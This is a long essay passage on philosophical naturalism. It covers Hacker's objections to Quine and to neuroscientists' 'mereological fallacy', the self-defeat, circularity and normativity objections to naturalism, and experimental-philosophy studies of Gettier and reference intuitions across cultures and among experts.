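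Hacker also rejects Quine's claim that science tells us what exists. He argues that no science, in the ordinary sense of the word, decides whether there was a plot to depose the king or whether Russell kept diaries as a child. In his view, philosophers don't decide such things either, but ask what it means to say that a law, a number or a possibility exists. The examples count less against Quine's claim if "science" is taken in his broad sense. Haack (1993), in *The two faces of Quine's naturalism*, understands that sense to cover all our presumed empirical knowledge, which would include what historians find out.

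Hacker thinks that Quine also failed to see what is at issue in scepticism. Asked how he knew that he was not a brain in a vat, Quine said that rigging up such a brain would be an implausible achievement at this stage. But the sceptic doubts everything we believe about what is technically possible, so the answer assumes what she questions. Hacker compares Quine's answer to answering Zeno, who argued that Achilles can never catch a tortoise with a head start, by pointing out that runners do overtake tortoises. Neither answer shows where the argument goes wrong, and Hacker thinks that only an examination of concepts like doubt and certainty can show where the sceptic's does.

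Hacker also objects to Quine's treatment of knowledge. In response to Gettier's cases, Quine proposed giving up the concept of knowledge "as a bad job" and speaking only of true beliefs and how firmly people hold them. Hacker replies that we can't remove the concept without affecting related ones. To remember something is to have kept knowledge of it, and to notice that the door is open is to know that it is open. Psychologists who study memory and perception would therefore lose much of their subject too. He thinks philosophers should describe such connections instead of looking for a definition. For instance, we can know where someone lives but not *believe* where she lives, and believe something passionately but not *know* it passionately.

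Hacker's argument that beliefs are not brain states is weaker. "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" is a kind of contradiction. He argues that if "I believe that it is raining" only reported the state of the speaker's brain, she could add "but it isn't" without conflict. But "*she* believes that it is raining, but it isn't" is consistent, and it ascribes the same belief to the same person. The conflict therefore seems to arise because people normally use "I believe that it is raining" to assert that it is raining, and it doesn't show what a belief consists in.

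Hacker makes a better point when he distinguishes an ability from whatever makes it possible. A car's horsepower, for example, is not an object under the bonnet. Many physicalists could accept this, since they say only that brain states *realise* beliefs.

### Can a brain believe something?

Hacker describes philosophy as a "tribunal" that can judge whether a scientific theory makes sense, but leaves it to scientists to determine whether the theory is false. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett argued that many neuroscientists had made claims that don't make sense. Francis Crick, for example, had written that what you see is what your brain believes is there. Bennett and Hacker reply that brains do not believe anything. They call this error the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, because it ascribes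 to a part of an animal what only the whole animal can do.

Bennett and Hacker draw on a remark in the *Investigations* that we can say only of a living human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. We judge that a woman can see because she looks at things, reaches for them and avoids obstacles. A brain does none of this, so they say that we have no idea what would count as a brain's seeing something. They accept that a person needs a brain to see, as an aeroplane needs engines to fly, but they hold that the person does the seeing, as the aeroplane does the flying.

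Daniel Dennett and John Searle replied to them at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 2005. Dennett agreed that parts of the brain don't have beliefs in the full sense, and noted that he had made a similar distinction in 1969. But he thinks they can have something like beliefs. A small child "sort of" believes that her father is a doctor before she understands what doctors do, and in a still weaker sense part of a brain can "sort of" believe there is a door ahead. We can then explain how a person thinks by describing simpler and simpler parts, until we reach parts so simple that a machine could do their work.

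Bennett and Hacker can object to the comparison because the child can already do some of what we expect of someone with this belief, such as answer a few questions about her father, while no part of a brain can do any of it.

Searle's main complaint was that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. A man's groans are evidence that he is in pain, but Searle thinks the pain itself is a conscious process in the brain. He sees nothing wrong with saying that thinking takes place in the brain, though he would not say that the brain thinks. Bennett and Hacker reply that if we ask where someone thought of an idea, the answer is "in the library" or "on the train". We do usually answer that way, but this hardly shows that it is senseless for a neuroscientist to ask which part of the body is responsible.

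In "split-brain" patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. When researchers briefly showed one such patient the word "spoon" to the left of the point she was looking at, the information reached only her right hemisphere. She said that she had seen nothing, yet her left hand picked out a spoon from a group of hidden objects. Researchers such as Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga concluded that the right hemisphere had seen the word. Bennett and Hacker insist that only the patient can see anything. But what she did with her hand suggests that she saw the word, while what she said suggests that she didn't. When our ordinary ways of telling whether someone has seen something conflict, we have a good reason to try a new way of speaking.

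The charge is more convincing when a scientist offers such language as an explanation. If someone says that we see because the brain forms an image and interprets it, we still need to know how the brain interprets images, which is very similar to what we wanted explained. Dennett's proposal avoids this problem only if the supposedly simpler parts are in fact simpler.

### Rules, measurements and new concepts

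Bennett and Hacker assume they can distinguish a rule for using "see" from a common belief about seeing. Quine doubted that any objective line separates the two. If he is right, a philosopher who claims to be clarifying a concept may just be defending an old theory.

Wittgenstein had already accepted much of this. In the Blue Book he distinguishes a *criterion*, which is part of what we mean by a word, from a *symptom*, which experience has shown to accompany the criterion. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a certain bacillus, finding the bacillus is the criterion and a sore throat is a symptom. But he adds that doctors may never decide which is which, and that this need not be a fault.

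A Wittgensteinian can therefore say that the same sentence may serve as a rule at one time and as a report at another. Hacker needs only the distinction between specifying a measure and stating a measurement. For example, until 1983 physicists measured how many metres light travels in a second. They then redefined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, which turned the figure from a finding into a rule that no experiment could show to be wrong. However, they made the change because they had learned to measure the speed of light so precisely. So we can often tell rules from findings, as Hacker says, but we can't always judge whether a rule is a good one without knowing the findings.

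Naturalists will add that scientists often improve concepts in this way. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein allows that people may reform their terminology for practical purposes, but says that philosophical confusions do not arise from such cases. He worries that we may mistake a new way of speaking for a discovery. In the *Blue Book* he imagines that people start to call a decayed tooth that doesn't hurt a case of "unconscious toothache". The phrase is harmless as long as everyone remembers what it means. But it may sound as if scientists had found pains that nobody feels, and philosophers may then argue about whether such pains are possible.

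This is useful advice, and it applies to the "maps" that neuroscientists find in the brain. Calling a pattern of cells a map can just mean that different cells respond to different places, and it doesn't follow that something in the brain reads the map.

Some changes of concept go deeper, though. In 1905 Einstein asked how we could establish that two distant events happen at the same time. He concluded that observers moving relative to one another can disagree about whether they do without either being wrong. Wittgenstein recommends this kind of question, but Einstein's conclusion also depended on an assumption about the speed of light that experiments could test. A careful description of how physicists used "at the same time" in 1900 would have omitted the observer's motion and left their mistake in place. In this case, clarifying a concept was part of building a theory.

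### Is this a theory of language?

Wittgenstein's own claims seem to break his ban on theories. "Philosophical problems arise from misunderstandings about language" sounds like a general hypothesis. Claims about how people use "see" or "believe" also sound like something linguists could check. Dennett made this complaint in 2005, when he accused Hacker of doing naive anthropology with himself as the only informant.

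A Wittgensteinian may answer that stating a rule is different from predicting what people will say. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares talk about words to giving the rules for chess pieces. A player who tells us that bishops move diagonally is stating a rule, not reporting a survey of players. But most words lack the agreed rules that chess has. Wittgenstein says in the *Blue Book* that we usually can't state the rules for the words we use, and that many words have no strict rules. This makes it difficult to show that a neuroscientist has broken one.

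Another answer, from Spiegel, is that Wittgenstein's followers need to reject only "quasi-scientific" theories, which imitate the way natural scientists explain things. They can then hold general views about language without contradicting themselves, but it becomes harder to dismiss a philosophical theory merely for being a theory. A critic would have to show that it copies scientific explanation where that is out of place.

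Wittgenstein also wrote that if anyone put forward theses in philosophy, it would be impossible to debate them, because everyone would agree. Bennett and Hacker's claim about brains fails this test, since Dennett and Searle, both competent English speakers, rejected it. A more modest approach fits the *Investigations* better. Wittgenstein describes his simple examples of language as "objects of comparison", which we compare with our actual language to notice similarities and differences, without insisting that it must match them. A philosopher who works like this can show a neuroscientist how far "the hemisphere saw the word" has moved from the everyday use of "see", and which inferences no longer hold. She cannot forbid the new use, and whether it is worth keeping will depend largely on what it helps neuroscientists explain.

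## Whether naturalism can justify itself

Wittgenstein's followers say that naturalists misunderstand what philosophy is for. Other critics argue that naturalism fails by its own standards, but whether it does depends on how much a naturalist claims.

The strong thesis is that all knowledge comes from experience and that the methods of science are the only legitimate way to investigate the world. Haug attributes the claim about methods to naturalists in Quine's tradition. The weak thesis is that philosophical claims about the world depend on the same total evidence as scientific ones, with no separate philosophical source of evidence. Someone who holds only the weak thesis can allow that basic logic and mathematics are a priori.

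### Is "all knowledge is empirical" an empirical finding?

The simplest objection is that the strong thesis defeats itself:

1. According to the strong thesis, we are justified in believing something only if experience supports it.
2. Experience does not support the strong thesis, since nobody can observe that there is no other source of knowledge.
3. Therefore, if the strong thesis is true, we are not justified in believing it.

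This wouldn't show that the thesis is false, but it would mean that nobody could have a good reason to accept it.

Naturalists reject the second premise. Biologists have excellent evidence that every living cell comes from an earlier cell, even though nobody can observe this either. The strong thesis could likewise be a hypothesis about inquiry, supported by the track record that Kornblith appeals to. It would then apply to itself, but there is nothing odd about that in a general hypothesis.

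This reply removes the contradiction. But a hypothesis has to fit all the evidence, and mathematicians have an outstanding record of reaching lasting results by proof. Quine had an explanation for this, but Maddy gave good reasons to doubt it. The record therefore supports the weak thesis better than the strong one, since the weak thesis makes no claim about mathematics.

The American philosopher George Bealer offers a more elaborate argument in his half of Bealer and Strawson's symposium *The Incoherence of Empiricism*. He reduces Quine's position to three principles:

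- A person's evidence consists of her experiences or observations.
- A theory is justified for her if and only if it belongs to the simplest comprehensive theory that explains all or most of this evidence.
- The natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, are that comprehensive theory.

It follows that we are justified in believing only what belongs to the natural sciences. But the principles contain words like "justified", "simplest" and "evidence", which the natural sciences don't need. So the principles don't belong to the natural sciences, and by their own standard we are not justified in believing them.

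Quine could try to define "justified" in terms of behaviour and physiology. But he argued that science has no need for definitions or synonyms, so by his own standard he would not be justified in adding one. If he instead introduces a new scientific term, he has to show that it is related to justification, and he faces the same problem.

This is a strong argument against Quine's austere picture of science. Bealer rejects the first principle and concludes that intuitions are evidence too. A naturalist could instead reject the third, and count psychology and the study of animal minds among the sciences. Bealer thinks those sciences could also do without words like "evidence". But if Kornblith is right about plovers, we can't explain how they survive without mentioning that their beliefs are reliably true, so at least one such notion is part of a science.

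Bealer also argues that empiricists rely on intuitions when they decide what counts as an observation or a simple explanation. If these intuitions are unreliable, so is everything that depends on them. If they are reliable, we should also trust our intuition that intuitions are evidence. In one of his examples, a driver passes thousands of white poodles that look like sheep and believes there is a sheep in the pasture. There is one, but it is hidden among the poodles. We judge that the driver doesn't know there is a sheep, and we treat our judgment as evidence against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

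The second half of this dilemma is doubtful. People could be good at telling observations from guesses, because others correct their mistakes, and still be poor judges of what counts as evidence in philosophy. Bealer himself says that our ordinary procedure for justifying beliefs lets us challenge any source of evidence. *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori* points out that the procedure can therefore start by counting intuitions as evidence without conflicting with empiricism. Kornblith can add that intuitions are empirical judgments.

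Laurence BonJour, another defender of a priori knowledge, argued in 1998 that empiricism leads to scepticism. Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. We experience only particular things.
2. To learn anything beyond what we experience, we need general principles of inference.
3. Experience of particular things cannot directly justify a general principle.
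4. Therefore, either we are justified in believing some principles a priori or we know almost nothing.

BonJour wrote that rejecting a priori justification amounts to "intellectual suicide". He thinks we can grasp the properties redness and greenness themselves, and so see that nothing can be both red and green all over. Casullo replies that BonJour explains only how we can think about red and green *things*. If thinking about particular things can justify a general principle, it is unclear why experiencing them could not.

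In *Reply to Bermudez and BonJour* (2006), Kornblith adds that BonJour demands too much by requiring reasons that a person can find by reflection. BonJour admits that we have no such reasons for trusting our memories, so by his standard we would know very little, whether or not some knowledge is a priori.

These replies show that BonJour shares the problem, but they don't show how experience could justify a principle of inference. As the problem of revising logic suggested, people may need some rules before they can learn anything from evidence. The self-defeat objection therefore refutes the strong thesis in Quine's austere form and leaves the claim about *all* knowledge doubtful in any form, but it doesn't refute the weak thesis.

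### Checking thermometers with thermometers

When naturalists cite the record of inquiry, they use scientific reasoning to support their trust in scientific reasoning. This leads to the charge of circularity:

1. An argument for trusting a method is worthless if it relies on that method.
2. Naturalists have no methods except those of science.
3. Therefore, any argument they give for trusting science is worthless.

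The first premise is too strong, because an argument can be circular in two ways. Suppose someone says that a newspaper's horoscopes are accurate because the newspaper says so, and everything it says is accurate. The conclusion is already among the premises, so the argument could not have reached any other. An argument can also be circular because it uses a method to test that same method, but this doesn't require assuming that the method will pass.

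Physicists had to do this with thermometers. Suppose we mark a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer at 0 in melting ice and at 100 in boiling water, and divide each scale evenly. In the same bath of hot water, the mercury may read 50 while the alcohol reads about 44. At least one must be wrong, but we can't check them against the true temperature, because we would need a thermometer to measure it.

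In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got round this by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave readings that differed by several degrees. Air thermometers gave closely matching readings even when he varied the density of the air, so he concluded that they were the better standard. Although he relied on thermometers throughout, he was still able to find a fault in one type, whereas comparing copies of the newspaper could not reveal an error in it.

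Such a check has limits, since two thermometers with the same fault may agree and both be wrong. Bealer makes a similar point about eyesight. A person with astigmatism can discover that he misjudges shapes, because he can compare what he sees with what he feels by touch. But if all his observations were unreliable and happened to fit together, he would have no way to discover the error.

Scientists can test methods of forming beliefs in the same way. Kornblith describes a study in which people compared several identical products. They tended to prefer those on the right, but when asked why, they said these were better made. The experimenters relied on their own observation and reasoning, and found that people's reflections on their reasons are a poor guide to what influences them. So an empirical study can count against a method that most of us trust.

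However, self-support is not enough to justify a method. Bealer imagines a political authority that deliberately makes only untestable claims, including the claim that it is a basic source of evidence, so it never fails a test. Tea-leaf readers make claims that can be tested, and they fail. Their readings contradict one another, other people don't confirm them, and their predictions don't come true.

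Barry Stroud raised a deeper form of the objection in the 1980s. A psychologist who studies how someone forms beliefs can compare those beliefs with that person's actual surroundings. She can't do this for all her own beliefs at once, since she would need some of them to make the comparison. If she thinks of everything she believes as a theory built from a little stimulation of her senses, as Quine recommends, she can't tell from this alone whether any of it is true.

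Quine replied that our theories can go wrong by making false predictions, and that there is no further question of whether science as a whole matches reality. He thus rejects Stroud's question rather than answering it. Checking beliefs against one another will not satisfy someone who doubts all of them at once.

But exceptionalists can't satisfy that person either. Casullo concedes that empiricists have no non-circular argument for trusting experience. Rationalists trust both experience and rational insight and can use one to support the other, but then they have nothing independent to support the first. The circularity objection thus shows that naturalists can't provide the guarantee Descartes wanted, which they had already stopped looking for, but it doesn't refute either the strong thesis or the weak one.

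### From how people reason to how they should

In 1978 researchers told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result in 5 per cent of healthy people. They asked how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. The most common answer, from 27 people, was 95 per cent. Only 11 gave the correct answer of about 2 per cent, which assumes that the test detects every real case. On that assumption, about 51 of every 1,000 people should test positive, and only one of them has the disease.

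A psychologist could explain how both groups reached their answers, but this would not tell us which answer people ought to give. Philosophers have used this difference to object to Quine's proposal that epistemology should become a part of psychology:

1. A theory of knowledge should tell us which beliefs we are justified in holding.
2. Psychologists describe and explain how people form beliefs.
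3. No description of how people form beliefs tells us by itself which beliefs are justified.
4. Therefore, psychology cannot replace the theory of knowledge.

Jaegwon Kim made the best-known version of this objection in *What is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988). Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. Kim says that belief is a psychological notion, truth is a semantic and metaphysical one, and only justification belongs specifically to epistemology. In his view, justification makes knowledge a normative concept, one we use to evaluate people's beliefs and not just to describe them. Kim argues that if Quine studies only what causes our beliefs, he has changed the topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalized Epistemology* quotes Quine's view that naturalized epistemology has much the same motive as traditional epistemology, which is to see how evidence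 relates to theory. But a cause of a belief need not be evidence for it. The 5 per cent figure caused many of the doctors to answer 95 per cent, though it did not support that answer.

Hilary Putnam was harsher in *Why reason can't be naturalized* (1982). He called Quine's position "sheer epistemological eliminationism", as Murphy notes in *Hilary Putnam's 'Why Reason Can't Be Naturalised'* (2014). In a passage reproduced in *Hilary Putnam on Thinking and Normativity*, he argues that it is self-refuting to deny that any thought is right or wrong, since the denial is itself a thought. (Critics of the Churchlands made a similar argument about belief.)

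Quine answered that he had never meant to drop norms. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), he treats them as a kind of engineering. An engineer can tell us how thick to make the beams if we want a bridge that will carry 40 tonnes, but she doesn't tell us that we must build one. Similarly, if the doctors want their confidence to match how often patients turn out to be ill, they should take into account how rare the disease is. This advice depends only on arithmetic and facts about patients. A doctor who ignores it will find that nearly all the people she was 95 per cent sure were ill are healthy.

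This is a good answer to the charge that naturalists can't criticise anyone's reasoning. It also lets Kornblith keep the distinction he draws in *Introduction: What Is Naturalistic Epistemology?* between how we arrive at our beliefs and how we ought to. But it leaves open whether anything justifies the aims, an issue Christopher Hookway explores in *Naturalism and Rationality*.

Suppose a doctor truthfully tells a patient that 2 in 100 people with her illness recover. The patient cares more about staying cheerful than about being right, so she persuades herself that she will probably recover. If norms are only advice about how to get what we want, she may be doing what she should. But her evidence doesn't support her belief, and this doesn't seem to depend on what she wants.

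Kornblith answers in his 2002 book that everyone has a reason to care about truth, because whatever we want, we need true beliefs about how to get it. The patient, for instance, needs an accurate idea of her chances to decide whether to accept a painful treatment. This explains why reliable ways of forming beliefs are valuable in general, but not what is wrong with her belief if she has no decisions left to make.

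Kim's objection therefore succeeds against replacement. It also counts against the strong thesis if we can *know* that a belief should fit the evidence whatever our aims are, since it is hard to see how experience could teach us this. But the objection does not affect the weak thesis, which concerns claims about the world. Physicists also judge how well evidence supports a theory, and no experiment in physics shows why they should care. If norms of evidence come from outside science, physicists depend on them as much as philosophers do.

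### What counts as science?

The last objection is that naturalists have no definition of "science" that makes their thesis both interesting and true:

1. "Science" means either careful inquiry of any kind or something close to the natural sciences.
2. If it means careful inquiry of any kind, then nobody denies that philosophers should use the methods of science.
3. If it means something close to the natural sciences, then the methods of science are not the only legitimate ones.
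4. Therefore, the thesis is either trivial or false.

The word "naturalism" makes this problem worse because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers with weak naturalist commitments define it loosely enough to include themselves, while those with strong commitments define it more strictly. In 1996 Stroud compared naturalism to world peace, which almost everyone supports while disagreeing about what to do in its name. He thought that if naturalists are willing to accept whatever we need to make sense of things, they might as well call their view open-mindedness. He also complained that people don't settle disputes about what counts as natural by naturalistic means, which raises the question in the title of *Can a Case for Naturalism Be Naturalized?* (2015).

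The third premise has a clear historical example. For centuries, popes cited a document in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave them power over the western Roman Empire. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed that it was a forgery. He pointed out, among other things, that it mentions "satraps" among the officials at Rome, a title that Romans of Constantine's time did not use for their own officials. Valla found this out without doing experiments or discovering any laws. If "science" means the natural sciences, his work refutes the strong thesis.

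Valla's work is compatible with the weak thesis. He relied on old texts that other people could read and compare, and a newly discovered text could have counted against his conclusions. A naturalist can say that philosophical claims about the world depend on evidence of this general kind without deciding whether history is a science. Papineau, for instance, claims that philosophy is synthetic and that it is a posteriori, and neither claim refers to science.

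Stated like this, the thesis isn't trivial. Bealer rejects it because he thinks an intuition about the driver and the poodles is as basic a form of evidence as seeing or touching something. Empirical evidence could also count against it. Casullo recommends that rationalists identify the mental processes behind rational insight and gather empirical evidence that these processes lead to true beliefs. If they found that philosophers can reliably judge substantive questions about the world independently of experience, the weak thesis would be false.

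The claim that philosophers and scientists share a *method* is harder to defend. If the method is to weigh the evidence and prefer simple explanations, then detectives and plumbers use it too. If it involves measurement and controlled experiments, most philosophers and some scientists don't use it. A naturalist who wants to say something more definite has to choose a particular feature of scientific work and ask philosophers to adopt it, as Ladyman and Ross did when they required metaphysical claims to unify scientific hypotheses. Their requirement is substantive, but it excludes a good deal of philosophy that other naturalists want to keep.

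## What experiments on philosophical intuitions have found

Bealer regards intuitions about cases as a basic source of evidence, while Kornblith regards them as ordinary empirical judgments. Both need to know how reliable these judgments are. A philosopher who rejects a definition of knowledge because of the case of Smith and the ten coins relies on her judgment that Smith lacks knowledge. If people who understood the story equally well judged it differently depending on where they grew up or what they had just read, some of them would be wrong, and she would need a reason to think she wasn't one of them. Whether people disagree in this way is an empirical question. Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have tried to answer it by presenting such cases to non-philosophers.

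### Bob, Jill and the stolen Buick

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at Rutgers University a new Gettier case, a story in which someone has a justified true belief but seems to lack knowledge. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone recently stole the Buick, or that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

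| Students' background | Really knows | Only believes |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 (26%) | 49 (74%) |
| East Asian | 13 (57%) | 10 (43%) |
| Indian subcontinent | 14 (61%) | 9 (39%) |

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had predicted the difference between Western and East Asian students because psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by overall similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge, but the car that led him to form it is not the car that makes it true. The researchers concluded that epistemologists who appeal to "our" intuitions may be describing little more than their own culture.

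This was a large conclusion to draw from small groups. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Gettier Across Cultures* that there were only 23 East Asian and 23 South Asian students, and that all of them answered in English. Kim and Yuan repeated the experiment and found no evidence of a cultural difference, according to FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies. When John Turri presented one of the original stories in stages to 27 people in India, 85 per cent denied that the person in it had knowledge.

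Machery and colleagues questioned people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In one of their stories, Paul Jones is worried because his wife Mary hasn't come home. He phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. This is a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. Participants first said whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital. They later chose between saying that he knows it and saying that he feels as if he knows it but actually doesn't.

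When they had this choice, between 65 and 95 per cent of people in each country denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, and the countries did not differ significantly. But on the simpler question, only about a third of the Bengali speakers denied knowledge. Machery and colleagues suspect that this is because the Bengali verb *jáná* doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing. People were far less likely to deny knowledge in a story where the person clearly did have it, which suggests that the longer wording doesn't simply encourage them to deny knowledge.

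The analysis covered only 245 of the 521 participants, mainly because it excluded people who thought the beliefs in the stories were unjustified. The pattern was much the same among all 409 participants who passed the comprehension checks.

Machery (2017) and a large team extended the research to 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages. Joshua Knobe, another leading experimental philosopher, says this work helped overturn the earlier claim about culture. The *Registered Replication Report* (2024) describes a larger test, with 4,724 participants in 19 regions. It followed up an experiment by Turri and colleagues in which people attributed knowledge about equally often in an ordinary case and in a Gettier case involving a counterfeit object. In the new test, participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in Gettier cases.

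That is good evidence that people in many places are sensitive to luck when they judge whether someone knows something, but it doesn't mean that nearly everyone agrees with philosophers. If 80 per cent of people attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases, a ratio of 1.86 implies that about 43 per cent also attribute it in the Gettier cases (more if the figure is a ratio of odds).

Some cultural variation may also remain. People are less willing to say that someone knows something when the evidence for the belief was misleading from the start, as with Paul's phone call, than when it was genuine, as with Jill's Buick. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey report that some of their results don't fit the assumption that this effect is the same in the United States and India.

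### Who is John talking about?

Another early experiment concerned names. Suppose John has heard only that Gödel proved a famous theorem, the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose also that a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John uses the name "Gödel", is he talking about the man who proved the theorem or the man who stole it?

On a *descriptivist* theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it, so John is talking about Schmidt. On a *causal-historical* theory, a name refers to the person at the start of the chain of uses that led to the speaker's own, so John is talking about Gödel. Saul Kripke devised the case to support the causal-historical theory, and most philosophers agree with him about the case.

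In 2004 Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich presented such cases to about 70 students in New Jersey and Hong Kong. The Western students gave the causal-historical answer about 57 per cent of the time, and the Hong Kong students about 32 per cent.

Later studies found a smaller difference. Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021) reanalysed the data from a meta-analysis by Noah van Dongen and colleagues, which also included other stories about names. Overall, 56 per cent of Western and 45 per cent of Asian answers were causal-historical. Some stories produced no significant difference, and at least one produced a difference in the opposite direction.

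Knobe thinks the disagreement within each culture is more surprising than the difference between them. It is strange that so many people would be wrong about how names work in their own language. But the wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement, since "Who is John talking about?" can also mean "Who does John have in mind?" Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot found that when people had to use the name, instead of judging what it refers to, they used it as the causal-historical theory predicts. This suggests that what people say about reference is a poor guide to how they refer to things.

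### The replication record

A team led by Florian Cova tested whether results from across experimental philosophy could be reproduced. Twenty research groups in eight countries repeated 40 experiments published between 2003 and 2015 and reproduced about 70 per cent of the original results. A similar project in psychology, reported in 2015, reproduced little more than a third.

Most of the 40 experiments compared people's answers to different versions of a story. Only a few compared demographic groups, and three of these failed to replicate. One of the three had originally found no difference, and the new experiment found one. The 2004 study of names was also one of the three, although other researchers have replicated it several times, even with children. This sample is too small to show how much groups differ, but it suggests that the early demographic findings, which philosophers discussed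 most, were not typical of the field's work.

### Knobe's case for stability

Knobe expected to find large differences between demographic groups and says he was "completely caught off guard" when he didn't. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (Knobe 2019) cites 30 studies in which a pattern found in one group also appeared in others. In his 2021 article, he adds that even disagreement tends to be stable across groups. When Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues asked people in many countries whether anyone could have free will in a deterministic universe, 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no. The split was similar in every region, with no significant differences. Toni Adleberg and colleagues examined 14 cases in which philosophers had suspected a difference between men and women, and found one in only one case, about whether we could be brains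 in vats.

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2023) call Knobe's account "seriously mistaken" and his picture of the research radically misleading. They counted 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences, as the education researcher Stephen Downes notes. Knobe replied that many of these studies are about personality or ways of thinking, not culture, age or gender. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he adds that even the studies that find significant differences show a surprising amount of similarity.

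Both sides could be right, since a study with enough participants can detect a small difference between groups that mostly agree. Knobe's point about the size of the differences matters more for most philosophical purposes. An 11-point difference over names is worth explaining, but it gives a philosopher little reason to think her judgment merely reflects where she grew up.

Stability doesn't make intuitions reliable, however. If 47 per cent of people say free will is possible in a deterministic universe and 53 per cent say it isn't, about half of them are wrong, even if the split is the same in every country. People can also have stable intuitions that contradict one another. In an experiment by Nichols and Knobe, most people said that nobody in a deterministic universe could be fully morally responsible for anything. But when the question was about Bill, who lives in that universe and kills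 his wife and children, most said he was fully responsible.

The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of two equally careless drivers, one of whom kills a child while the other gets home safely. We may feel that the lucky driver deserves little blame, that the unlucky one deserves a lot, and that the outcome alone can't change how much blame someone deserves. At least one of these intuitions must be wrong, even if everyone shares all three.

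### Should we suspend judgment about unusual cases?

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery argues that philosophers should give up much of their reliance on cases. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Judgments about many philosophical cases vary with things that have nothing to do with the truth, such as the judge's background or the order of the cases.
2. Judgments that vary in this way are unreliable.
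3. The cases that produce this variation tend to be unusual, and to separate features that normally go together.
4. Most other philosophical cases are like this too, so our judgments about them are probably also unreliable.
5. We should therefore suspend judgment about such cases.

The third step keeps the argument from leading to general scepticism. Machery accepts that we can usually tell whether the postman knows our address. He thinks we go wrong when, for example, a story separates a person's memories from her body, because our everyday concepts developed for situations where the two stay together.

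Ernest Sosa questions whether the people in these experiments really disagree. Readers add details that a story leaves out, and people from different backgrounds may add different ones. A student who assumes that Jill would never buy a foreign car may think Bob has a better reason for his belief than the story mentions. She could then say that Bob knows, without contradicting someone who doesn't assume this. The objection is fair for some experiments, but it also raises a problem for philosophers, who fill in details too and may not be discussing the same case.

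A more serious problem for Machery is that the evidence for his first step has weakened. His own later research found that judgments about Gettier cases are widely shared. These cases also need not be strange, since people do replace stolen cars and anyone might look at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. His argument is more convincing for brain transplants and for moral dilemmas that hardly anyone has faced.

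Weinberg makes the more modest objection that, even if intuitions are often right, we don't know when they fail. We know that we see poorly in the dark, so we can bring a lamp, but philosophers have no comparable account of the conditions in which their intuitions go wrong. Experiments could help provide one, so his objection is a reason to study intuitions further and to be cautious about them in the meantime.

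### Do experts judge better?

Defenders of the armchair method often reply that it doesn't matter what untrained people think. They argue that we don't survey the public about physics, and that philosophers have spent years learning to read cases carefully and draw relevant distinctions. Williamson gives one version of this *expertise defence*, claiming that philosophical training weeds out mistaken judgments.

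Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the defence on professional philosophers. They used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you act. In one version you can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another you can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. People tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just read about pushing someone.

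In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order in which cases were presented influenced philosophers' judgments at least as much as those of other academics. Philosophers also gave different answers about a deadly disease depending on whether the options gave the number of people who would live or, equivalently, the number who would die. Neither effect was smaller when participants had to stop and consider other ways of describing the case, or among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues.

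These results are strong evidence against the claim that training protects philosophers from irrelevant influences. They don't show that training has no benefits, and they concern difficult moral choices, so philosophers might still be more consistent in their judgments about knowledge or reference. Knobe cites a study by David Yaden and Derek Anderson in which personality and demographic factors predicted almost none of professional philosophers' views. So at least some potentially worrying influences seem to be weak among philosophers.

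The comparison with physicists is also weak because expertise usually depends on feedback. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, but a philosophy student who says that Smith lacks knowledge finds out only whether her teachers agree. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich suspected that students either learn to give the standard answers or leave the subject, in which case agreement among professors would be weak evidence that those answers are right.

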